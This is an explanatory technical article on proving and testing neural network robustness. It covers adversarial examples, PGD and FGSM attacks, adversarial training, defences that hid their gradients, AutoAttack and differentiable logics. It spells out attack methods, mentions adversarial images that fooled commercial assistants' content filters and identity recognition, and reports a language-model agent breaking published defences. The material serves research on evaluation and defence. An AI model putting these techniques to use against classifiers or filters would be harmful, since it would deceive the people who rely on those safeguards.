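# Formal verification of neural network robustness and its limits

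## What does it mean for a network to be robust at every nearby input?

Formal verification of neural network robustness is the attempt to prove mathematically that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. It combines program verification, which proves that software meets a written specification, with machine learning, which produces software by fitting it to examples. The two fields had little to do with each other until researchers found that an image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that no person could tell from the original. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example.

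Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described adversarial examples for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and used optimisation to search for the smallest change to each image that would make a classifier mislabel it. Changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. The failures therefore lie in particular directions that a search finds easily but random noise seldom hits.

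A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a mostly arithmetic explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a weighted sum of n inputs has weights of average size a, moving every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases it by ε·a·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with a = 0.01 and ε = 0.007 the increase is about 10.5. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel and shift the sum by about 0.03. In a demonstration on the image classifier GoogLeNet, they flipped the answer by changing each input by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

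The problem is still open. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a conventionally trained network that classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but got none right when an attacker could shift each colour value by 8/255 of its range. Training for robustness helps only partly. Of four classifiers trained this way that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues list in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), the best fell from 79.7% to 62.3% accuracy under attacks of at most 4/255, and the weakest from 71.0% to 42.2%. Commercial assistants that read images are also vulnerable. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used public models to craft perturbed images that misled GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, among others.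 Their attacks on identity recognition and content filters succeeded 22% to 100% of the time.

A proof needs a precise statement, and "recognises cats correctly" is not one. As Albarghouthi points out in his textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), people use deep learning for such tasks because nobody can define them mathematically. They can still state partial requirements mathematically. Robustness is the most studied of these, since it requires only an image with a known label and a notion of "nearby".

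### The network as a function

A neural network is a function f from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the input x has 784 entries. Each layer multiplies its inputs by constants called weights, adds other constants, and applies a non-linear function to each result. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built this way is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces joined along creases.

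The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The softmax function can turn the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so the answer is right when the margin is positive.

Training chooses a network's weights using a training set, which contains inputs with their correct labels, and a loss, a number that measures how far an output is from the desired one. For classifiers, the loss is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. The gradient of the loss gives its slope with respect to each weight, and training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the input, with the weights fixed. It then shows which small changes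 to an image raise the loss fastest, and attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) use it to search for adversarial examples.

Which inputs count as nearby depends on how distance is measured. A norm, written ‖·‖, measures the size of a change. The maximum norm (L∞) takes the largest change to any single coordinate, while the Euclidean norm (L2) is straight-line distance. The ε-ball around an input x̂ contains every input within distance ε of it. Under the maximum norm, this ball is a cube. With ε = 0.1, each of the 784 pixels may increase or decrease by up to a tenth of its range, independently of the others.

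The rest of the notation comes from logic. ∀x means "for every x", ∃x means "there exists an x", ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The properties that verifiers deal with mostly have the form

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

where the precondition P picks out a set of inputs and the postcondition Q states what must hold of the outputs. An input that satisfies P while its output violates Q is a counterexample.

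### A network with two neurons

Real networks are too large to inspect by hand, so it helps to have one that is not. The following network has a single input and two ReLU neurons, chooses between two classes, and outputs the margin of the correct class directly:

m(x) = 0.5 + 0.5·ReLU(x + 1) − 6.5·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The input of interest is x̂ = 0, where the margin is 1 and the answer is right. For x below −1, both neurons output zero and the margin is 0.5. The first neuron switches on at x = −1, and the margin then rises with slope 0.5, passing through 1 at x = 0 and reaching 1.25 at x = 0.5. The second neuron switches on there, changing the slope to −6. The margin crosses zero at x = 17/24, about 0.708, and falls to −1.75 at x = 1.

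With one input, the ε-ball around 0 is the interval from −ε to ε. For ε = 1 the property "m is positive throughout the ball" is false, because m(1) = −1.75. For ε = 0.7 it is true, but the smallest margin in the interval is only 0.05, at x = 0.7.

### Four definitions of robustness

Positive margin throughout a ball is one of several definitions of "robust". *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) collects four that different training methods already used, often implicitly. All four apply to every input in the same ball but differ in what they require of the output.

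Classification robustness requires the correct class y to have the highest score everywhere in the ball:

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ argmax f(x) = y

Here argmax picks out the class with the highest score. Some authors replace the true label y with the network's own answer at x̂, so that the definition covers stability but not correctness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) does this, and notes that a network then counts as robust even if it is confidently wrong at x̂, provided it gives the same wrong answer at every nearby input.

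Strong classification robustness replaces the comparison of scores with a threshold η on the probability of the correct class, written f(x)_y:

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x)_y > η

Gradient-based training can use a probability, which changes smoothly, but not argmax, which jumps from one class to another and has no useful slope.

Standard robustness, also known as ε-δ robustness, ignores classes and limits how far the output may move from its value at the centre:

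∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

Lipschitz robustness makes that limit proportional to the distance travelled, with a constant L:

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x̂‖

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when the outputs are probabilities and η is at least one half, because the other classes then share less than half of the probability and none of them can exceed the correct class. The implication can fail when η is below one half. With η = 0.4 and three classes, for example, the correct class might have probability 0.41 while another has 0.45. The converse is also false, as the two-neuron network shows. With two classes, softmax turns a margin m into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is about 0.512 at x = 0.7. The network is therefore classification-robust on the ball with ε = 0.7, but not strongly so at η = 0.52, the value used in Casadio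 and colleagues' experiments.

Second, Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. Inside the ball, the distance from x̂ is at most ε, so the output moves by at most ε·L, and standard robustness holds with δ = ε·L. Standard robustness, however, allows the output to change by the full δ immediately beside x̂. Casadio and colleagues observe that a model can satisfy standard robustness and yet violate the Lipschitz condition for every L. This is true of functions in general. For example, √|x| stays within 0.1 of its value at zero for all |x| ≤ 0.01, but it is infinitely steep at zero. But as Brau and colleagues point out, every feed-forward network made of standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, with attention layers as the exception. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) bounds the constant of a ReLU network using the size and number of its weights and the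 number of its layers. In practice, the constant is usually unknown, and the estimates that are quick to compute are far too large.

In general, neither pair implies the other. Casadio and colleagues imagine an image that a network classifies as a 7 with a probability of 51%. If a small perturbation raises this to 91%, classification robustness holds because the class is unchanged, but standard robustness fails because the output has moved a long way. If the probability instead drops to 49%, the class changes although the output has hardly moved. The same happens in the two-neuron network if its margin is treated as the output. On the ball with ε = 1, the margin moves by at most 2.75, so standard robustness with δ = 3 holds, but the classification is wrong at x = 1. On the ball with ε = 0.7, the classification is correct everywhere, but standard robustness with δ = 0.5 fails.

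The margin at the centre connects the pairs. If no score moves by more than δ, the top score can fall by at most δ and the runner-up can rise by at most δ, so the answer stays the same as long as the margin at x̂ exceeds 2δ. With a known Lipschitz constant, this gives a guaranteed radius from a single evaluation of the network, which is the main theorem in Brau and colleagues' tutorial. The guaranteed radius is safe but can be much smaller than the true one. In the two-neuron network, the margin at 0 is 1 and the steepest slope anywhere is 6, which guarantees a radius of 1/6, while the true radius is about 0.708.

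Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both classification definitions where possible, because they forbid any decision boundary inside the ball and some inputs lie close to one. If the balls around two training images with different labels overlap, a point in the overlap would need both labels, which no network can satisfy. This objection is sound for ambiguous data but has less force where the images are clear and ε is small, which Casadio and colleagues grant is true of most datasets. They also grant that classification robustness is the easiest of the four definitions to interpret, because it has no second parameter to choose. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) write in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that it is still the property that verification research studies most.

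### One counterexample against any number of passed tests

All four definitions begin with ∀x, and this makes them much easier to refute than to prove. The negation of "every x in the ball satisfies Q" is "some x in the ball violates Q":

¬(∀x: Q(f(x))) is the same as ∃x: ¬Q(f(x))

A single failing input therefore proves that the network is not robust. For the two-neuron network with ε = 1, x = 1 is a counterexample, and anyone can check it by computing one number. Passing at some inputs does not prove robustness at the rest. The points −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5 all pass, with margins of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and a tester who plotted them might even conclude that the network grows safer as x increases.

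More tests make finding a failure more likely, but how much more depends on the size of the failing region. Here that region covers about 15% of the interval, so ten random points would all miss it about one time in five. Random testing is far less reliable for images. Casadio and colleagues sampled random points from the balls around images of clothing and traffic signs and found that 100% met the standard robustness condition and over 98% met the strong classification condition. They considered these figures deceptive because random sampling in so many dimensions misses the harder adversarial examples, and they left the measure out of their detailed analysis.

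Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, distinguish verification from testing, in which engineers try a system under several conditions and observe what happens. They attribute the weakness of existing defences against adversarial examples to a lack of verification. The distinction is an old one in software, where Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recalls that Dijkstra allowed an exception for functions with finitely many inputs, because one can try them all. A network that classifies digital images technically has finitely many inputs, but if each of 784 pixels may shift by one grey level up or down, there are up to 3^784 images to try, a number with 375 digits.

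A proof has to cover the whole ball without checking every point, so it uses the function's shape. When ε = 0.7, the margin only rises between −0.7 and 0.5, so its smallest value there is m(−0.7) = 0.65. It only falls between 0.5 and 0.7, so its smallest value there is m(0.7) = 0.05. Both values are positive, so two evaluations and an argument about slopes prove that the property holds at all of the infinitely many points in the ball. Verifiers automate this kind of reasoning for networks with far more creases, usually by searching for a counterexample and showing that none can exist.

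### Checking a network and training one

A verifier takes the weights as given. Training can change them, and that makes it a different problem. Writing f_w for the network with weights w, the verifier has to decide whether

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f_w(x))

is true for one particular w. Training for the property means finding a w that makes it true, and the network must still fit its data. In the two-neuron example a verifier can only report that the property fails for ε = 1. A training procedure might lower the weight 6.5 to 2.5, after which the margin at x = 1 is 0.25 and the property holds on the whole interval.

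According to *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023), the biggest obstacle to verification is that most networks do not learn the desired property from data. Even a better verifier cannot prove a property that the network lacks. Training aimed at the property can help, but it does not guarantee that the network will have it. Adversarial training, for instance, fits the network to the worst inputs that an attack can find near each example. Brau and colleagues note that the attack only approximates the true worst case, so the loss that training reduces may be lower than the true worst-case loss. The trained network must therefore still be verified. If the verifier fails to prove the property, engineers retrain the network and check again, a loop that Casadio and colleagues call the continuous verification cycle.

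## How does projected gradient descent look for a violation, and what does finding none show?

Random sampling in an ε-ball seldom finds the inputs at which a network fails, so attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps that increase the loss and moves the point back into the ball whenever it leaves. It is called descent because increasing the loss is the same as descending on the loss with its sign reversed. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used PGD both to attack trained networks and to train more robust ones, and it has been the standard attack since.

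### The attack step by step

The attack starts either at the original image x̂ or at a random point in the ball around it, and the network's weights w stay fixed throughout. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the loss L for every input coordinate at once. Each coordinate then moves by a fixed amount α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the new point is not an allowed input, the attack replaces it with the nearest allowed one. This replacement is the projection, written Π. With y for the correct label, one step is

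x^(t+1) = Π( x^(t) + α·sign(∇_x L(f_w(x^(t)), y)) )

The attack repeats this step until the answer is wrong or it reaches a step limit. It can then restart from another random point.

Using only the sign of the gradient suits the maximum norm. If no coordinate may change by more than α, a linear function increases most when every coordinate changes by exactly α in the direction of its gradient's sign. Under the Euclidean norm, the best move follows the gradient itself, so the step becomes α·∇L/‖∇L‖.

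Projection is cheap for both norms. For the maximum norm it clips each coordinate separately:

Π(z)_i = min(max(z_i, x̂_i − ε), x̂_i + ε)

Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1, which only tightens the bounds. With ε = 0.1, a pixel that starts at 0.95 may range from 0.85 to 1. For the Euclidean norm, projection shortens the whole change if it is too long:

Π(z) = x̂ + (z − x̂)·min(1, ε/‖z − x̂‖)

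Suppose two pixels have moved by 0.3 and 0.4, and ε = 0.25. Clipping reduces both changes to 0.25. The Euclidean length of the change is 0.5, so Euclidean projection halves both changes, to 0.15 and 0.2. Clipping works for any box, so *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) uses it to run PGD on regions with different bounds for each coordinate.

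A single step of size ε from x̂ gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with which Goodfellow and colleagues flipped GoogLeNet's answer:

x′ = x̂ + ε·sign(∇_x L(f_w(x̂), y))

This point is already in the ball, so only the limits on pixel values can still require clipping. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the method's designers wanted speed rather than the best possible attack. The method uses only the slope at x̂, and the slope may change before the step ends.

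### How the attack misses a violation

In the two-neuron network from the previous section, the margin at x̂ = 0 is 1, and for ε = 1 the property fails everywhere beyond x ≈ 0.708. The margin has slope 0.5 at 0, so an attack that follows the gradient to reduce the margin moves left. With α = 0.25 it reaches −0.25, −0.5, −0.75 and −1, where the margins are 0.875, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5. It stops at −1 because the ball ends there and the margin is flat further left, so it finds no counterexample. Smaller steps or more of them would end at the same place.

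A random restart can help, because projected gradient descent reaches the violation at x = 1 from any start to the right of 0.5. These starts form the violation's basin, which covers a quarter of the interval. Ten uniform restarts all miss the basin with probability 0.75^10, or about 5.6%, while ten random points tested without a gradient all miss the violation about 20% of the time.

That advantage can disappear in higher dimensions, and MNIST images have 784 of them. If a basin covers a quarter of each side of a ten-dimensional cube, it fills (1/4)^10 of the volume, so a restart lands in it about one time in a million. With 100,000 restarts, the chance that all of them miss is still about 90%.

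Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at many local maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist. If none of 100,000 restarts finds such a maximum, its basin probably fills less than about 0.003% of the ball. The ten-dimensional basin above is about one-thirtieth that size.

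Their own results depend on how hard the attack tries. For a network trained on MNIST with ε = 0.3, they measured the share of test images that the network still labelled correctly under attack:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

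About one image in 25 withstood the weakest PGD attack but not the strongest. An unsuccessful attack proves only that the network is right at the points the attack visited. The share of test cases in which an attack finds no counterexample, here called attack-tested satisfaction, is therefore an upper bound on the share in which the property holds. Further attacks can lower this figure but not raise it. Papers on image classifiers usually call this figure robust accuracy.

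### Training on what the attack finds

Adversarial training uses the attack to choose its training data. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min_w E_(x,y) [ max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} L(f_w(x′), y) ]

Here E is the average over examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is training the network to make its worst-case loss as small as possible.

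For each batch of images, training first runs PGD with the weights fixed, which turns every image x into a perturbed image x′. It then updates the weights as if x′ were an ordinary training image with label y:

w ← w − η·∇_w L(f_w(x′), y)

where η is the learning rate. The update treats x′ as a constant, although a different w would have led the attack to a different x′. Mądry and colleagues used one random start per image, since each image comes round again later and then gets a new start.

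In the two-neuron network, the second neuron's weight of 6.5 causes the failure, and whether the update lowers it depends on x′. If the attack returns x′ = 1, the second neuron is active and the update lowers the weight. If the attack returns x′ = −1, the neuron is off, so the gradient for its weight is zero and the update doesn't change it. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a wrong x′ can even make the whole weight gradient zero and halt training.

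Danskin's theorem justifies treating x′ as a constant in some cases. If the loss is smooth in the weights and only one input attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at that input. Mądry and colleagues also stated that when several inputs tie for the maximum, stepping against a non-zero gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss.

Latorre et al. (2023) refuted this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. As a simple illustration, suppose a network has two weights, u and v, both 0. Its loss is 2u + v plus a constant at one worst input, and v − u plus the same constant at another. The gradient at the first input is (2, 1). Stepping against it with learning rate η lowers the first loss by 5η but raises the second by η, so the worst-case loss rises however small η is. Lowering v alone would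 have reduced both losses. Latorre et al. proposed a corrected direction, which made robustness rise faster early in training. Plain PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling values between layers, and they report that current theory cannot explain why.

PGD often returns only a local maximum, and the theoretical guarantee is then even weaker. Mądry and colleagues argue that such a point is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This does not limit the loss elsewhere in the ball. If the true maximum of the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, were below ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the correct class would have a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so the network would be robust. PGD can underestimate this maximum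 but never overestimate it. In the two-neuron network, the attack from the centre ends with a loss of about 0.47, which is below ln 2, while the true maximum is about 1.91.

Training against a weak attack can fail completely. Mądry and colleagues used FGSM to train a large network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, allowing changes of up to 8/255. The network classified 95.1% of images correctly under FGSM but none under seven-step PGD, because it had fitted the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. Starting FGSM's single step from a random point helps up to a certain radius. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a network trained this way kept 43.17% accuracy under a strong set of attacks at 8/255, but one trained for 12/255 kept none.

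When trained with seven-step PGD, the same large network had 50.0% accuracy under that attack and 45.8% under twenty steps. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Such a drop in accuracy is still typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average.

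### Defences that hid the gradient

An attack that follows gradients also fails when the gradient doesn't show which way to move. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. The rounded value stays constant under tiny changes, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD does not move, even though the misclassified images still exist.

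Many published defences worked in this way, some unintentionally. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year, none of which came with a proof. Seven relied on unusable gradients. The causes were operations without a useful derivative, random changes to the input or the network, and computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely, leaving at most 9% accuracy, and partly broke the other.

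The repairs were often simple. For an operation like rounding, the attack runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if the operation left its input unchanged. For a randomised defence, it averages the gradient over many random draws. Adversarial training did not depend on hidden gradients, and the attacks did not disprove the robustness Mądry and colleagues had reported for it.

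Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

The two-neuron network shows several of these signs when PGD starts from the centre, since PGD misses the violation however large ε becomes, while random sampling soon finds it. Yet the network's gradient isn't hidden; it points the wrong way at 0. The list can also miss real cases. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise using it as a sufficient test, because a defence can show none of the five signs and still seem robust because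 of poor gradients.

### AutoPGD and AutoAttack

A badly chosen step size or loss could spoil even an honest evaluation. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) aims to remove these choices. Its version of PGD, AutoPGD, starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and checks its progress at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. The user sets only the number of steps.

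A subtler problem was that the gradient of the usual loss can become zero when the margin is large. Multiplying the margin of the two-neuron network by 1,000 changes none of its answers, but at x = 0 the wrong class now has a probability of about e^(−1000), which a computer stores as zero. The gradient is then zero too, and PGD never leaves its starting point. Croce and Hein found the same effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again. Their alternative loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so any common factor cancels.

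AutoAttack runs AutoPGD with each of the two losses and adds two other kinds of attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients. The variety matters because a better step size cannot fix a search that starts in the wrong basin. In the two-neuron network, AutoPGD's first step would move every starting point below 0.5 to −1.

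Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

### Evaluation by attack in 2025 and 2026

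AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. In late 2020 RobustBench listed a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues' paper at 44.04% robust accuracy, close to what their own attacks had shown. Four newer defences on the same list had 1.35% or less, and the top model had about 66%. By 2026 the most robust of the 98 models that Bunzel took from the leaderboard reached 75.28%. All these figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) notes that computing the exact value is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every network.

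Researchers commonly report results for several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, gives results for FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and AutoAttack. To save computing time, some researchers test on only part of the data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and a reduced set of attacks, and its accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's.

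Tracking an attack's progress is no substitute for counting how often it succeeds. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked small networks trained on images of clothing, using 20 steps of 0.25ε and keeping the worst result of three random starts. Networks with quite different accuracy under attack had similar average loss curves, though the number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished them better.

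Designers can also tune a defence to a fixed set of attacks, so *RobustBench* invites outsiders to submit attacks tailored to a particular defence. Such attacks keep finding errors. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), later work showed that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can hide gradients under some settings. Flawed gradients also inflated the reported robustness of defences that clean images with a diffusion model before classifying them.

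In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They also tested whether language models could carry out the attacks. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, broke 75% of defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. The best agent on the original code broke 21%.

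## How is a logical constraint turned into a loss to train on?

Adversarial training has a ready-made loss, because the ordinary classification loss rises whenever the correct class loses probability. Most other requirements have none. Suppose an engineer wants a photo classifier to be decisive about whether a picture shows a person, although "person" is not one of its classes. With p for the combined probability of baby, boy, woman and similar classes, one way to write the requirement is

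p < 0.05 ∨ p > 0.95

where ∨ means "or" and its counterpart ∧ means "and". Gradient methods cannot use this formula directly, because it is either true or false and so has no slope. A differentiable logic is a set of rules that turns such a formula into a number whose gradient can guide training. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, proposed one of the first for neural networks, and the example is adapted from theirs. The name is short for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic.

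### The DL2 translation

The smallest formulas in DL2 compare two quantities t and t′, which may be constants, network outputs or anything computed from them with a usable gradient. The loss of "t is at most t′" is the amount by which t is too large:

L(t ≤ t′) = max(t − t′, 0)

The loss of t ≠ t′ is a fixed positive constant ξ when the two are equal and zero otherwise. DL2 builds the remaining comparisons from these two. Equality means ≤ in both directions, which gives the loss |t − t′|, and t < t′ means t ≤ t′ together with t ≠ t′. Larger formulas follow two rules:

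L(A ∧ B) = L(A) + L(B)

L(A ∨ B) = L(A) · L(B)

Losses are never negative, so a sum of two losses is zero only if both are zero, while a product is zero if either factor is zero. Applying this at every level of a formula gives the main theorem in Fischer and colleagues' paper, which states that the loss is zero exactly when the formula holds.

In the example about people, p = 0.3 misses the first alternative by 0.25 and the second by 0.65, so the loss is their product, 0.1625. The slope of the loss in p is 1 − 2p = 0.4, so training lowers p towards the nearer alternative. At p = 0.7 the slope is −0.4, so training raises p. The slope is zero only at p = 0.5.

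DL2 handles negation by rewriting the formula before translating it into a loss. It cannot compute the loss of a negated formula from the loss of the original alone. For example, the loss of m > 0, where m is a margin, is zero at both m = 1 and m = 0.1, so it doesn't show how far the margin would have to fall to make the formula false. The rewriting moves each "not" inward until it reaches a comparison, then replaces that comparison with its opposite. ¬(A ∧ B) becomes ¬A ∨ ¬B, ¬(A ∨ B) becomes ¬A ∧ ¬B, and ¬(t ≤ t′) becomes t′ < t. "If A then B" becomes ¬A ∨ B.

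The theorem only covers where the loss is zero. Elsewhere, the slope of the loss depends heavily on the formula. Suppose a constraint joins four comparisons with "or" and the network misses each by 0.1. The loss is the product of the gaps, 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, and its slope in each gap is the product of the other three, 0.001. If "and" joined the same comparisons, the loss would be the sum of the gaps, 0.4, and each slope would be 1, a thousand times steeper. The "or" slope also shrinks as training closes the gaps, and is one millionth when each gap is 0.01. When each gap is 10, the slope is 1,000, so even the choice of units changes how strongly an "or" influences training.

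### How DL2 trains on nearby inputs

A robustness constraint has to hold at every x in a ball around the training example x̂. Fischer and colleagues handle this as adversarial training does, by alternating an attack with a weight update. For each batch of training examples, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes the conditions that confine x to a convex set out of the formula, provided that projecting onto the set is cheap. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, as the ε-balls do.)
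2. Starting from the negation of the constraint, without those conditions, it runs PGD inside the set to make the negation's loss as small as possible. A loss of zero means that PGD has found a counterexample.
3. It changes the weights to lower the loss of the original constraint at the point PGD found.

The two-neuron network from the first section shows why the ball has to come out of the formula. With ε = 0.7 the network is robust. The negated constraint is "x is in the ball and the margin is at most zero", which DL2 translates as

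max(|x| − 0.7, 0) + max(m(x), 0)

This sum is smallest at x ≈ 0.708, just outside the ball, where the margin is zero and the total is about 0.008. At x = 0.7 the total is 0.05. An optimiser without projection would therefore move slightly outside the ball to reduce the margin by a larger amount, and would return a point that is not a counterexample. Fischer and colleagues explain that, in general, the two terms differ in magnitude, so gradient methods greedily reduce one and do little to reduce the other. Projection keeps the first term at zero, so only the second is left to minimise.

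Negating the constraint matters just as much, because the constraint's own loss gives PGD no direction to follow until it happens to land on a counterexample. At x = 0 the margin is 1, so the constraint m > 0 holds and its loss is zero, as it is everywhere to the left of x ≈ 0.708. The loss of the negation, max(m(x), 0), has value 1 and slope 0.5 at x = 0, which gives PGD a direction. In this network it is the wrong direction, and the search moves left and gets stuck at −1, as it did with the classification loss. A search that starts at x = 0.6, where the slope is −6, reaches the violation.

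The weight update should use the constraint's own loss. If PGD with ε = 1 returns x = 1, the loss is 1.75 and the update lowers the weight 6.5, as in adversarial training. DL2's loss is zero whenever the constraint holds, even narrowly, so if PGD returns x = −1, no weight changes. The classification loss would still have increased the margin slightly.

Fischer and colleagues want to maximise the probability that a random example has no counterexample, and they use the losses as a proxy for this. Minimising the average loss can favour different weights. For example, reducing one violation from 10 to 5 lowers the total loss by 5, but that example still violates the constraint. Completely repairing forty violations of 0.1 lowers the total by only 4.

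### Searching with the constraint's own loss

Later work often drops the negation. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, describe property-driven training as choosing weights that minimise the largest loss of the postcondition over all inputs that satisfy the precondition. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, use the same scheme and add the ordinary prediction loss:

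min_w E [ L_pred + λ · max_{‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε} L_φ(x) ]

Here L_φ is the loss of the constraint φ, and λ is its weight. A perfect inner search could either maximise the constraint's loss or minimise the negation's loss, since either would find a counterexample whenever one exists. With PGD the choice makes a large difference, because DL2's loss is flat wherever the constraint holds.

In an experiment that shows the effect, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used DL2 to train small networks to keep the score of the correct class above a threshold throughout each ball. When they attacked these networks by maximising DL2's own loss, they found no counterexample for any test image. They then attacked the same networks with the loss from their new logic, which for this constraint differs from DL2's only in that it does not stop at zero. The share of test images for which the attack found no counterexample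 fell from 100% to 62.7% on handwritten digits and to 39.4% on images of clothing. The first attack had failed because it had no usable gradient, which is also why several defences in the previous section looked strong.

The flaw comes from combining DL2's loss with a search that maximises it. DL2's original 2019 algorithm minimises the loss of the negated constraint, which would have had a nonzero gradient at the same points. Comparisons that use DL2's loss in the newer scheme therefore test a weaker method than the original.

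### Fuzzy logics, STL and QLL

Other logics avoid the flat region by using a different range of values, or take their connectives from older theory. Fuzzy logics, which date back to the early twentieth century, give every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, where 1 means fully true. Their versions of "and" are called t-norms. The result of a t-norm doesn't depend on the order or grouping of its inputs, never falls when an input rises, and equals y when the inputs are y and 1. Training with such a logic minimises 1 minus the constraint's degree of truth.

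Fuzzy logics do not usually include comparisons between arbitrary numbers, so researchers have to add them. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, set the truth of x ≤ y to

1 − max(x − y, 0) / (|x| + |y| + 0.05)

This measures the violation relative to the size of the numbers. The false statements 21 ≤ 20 and 21,000 ≤ 20,000 both score about 0.024 below full truth, whereas DL2 gives them losses of 1 and 1,000.

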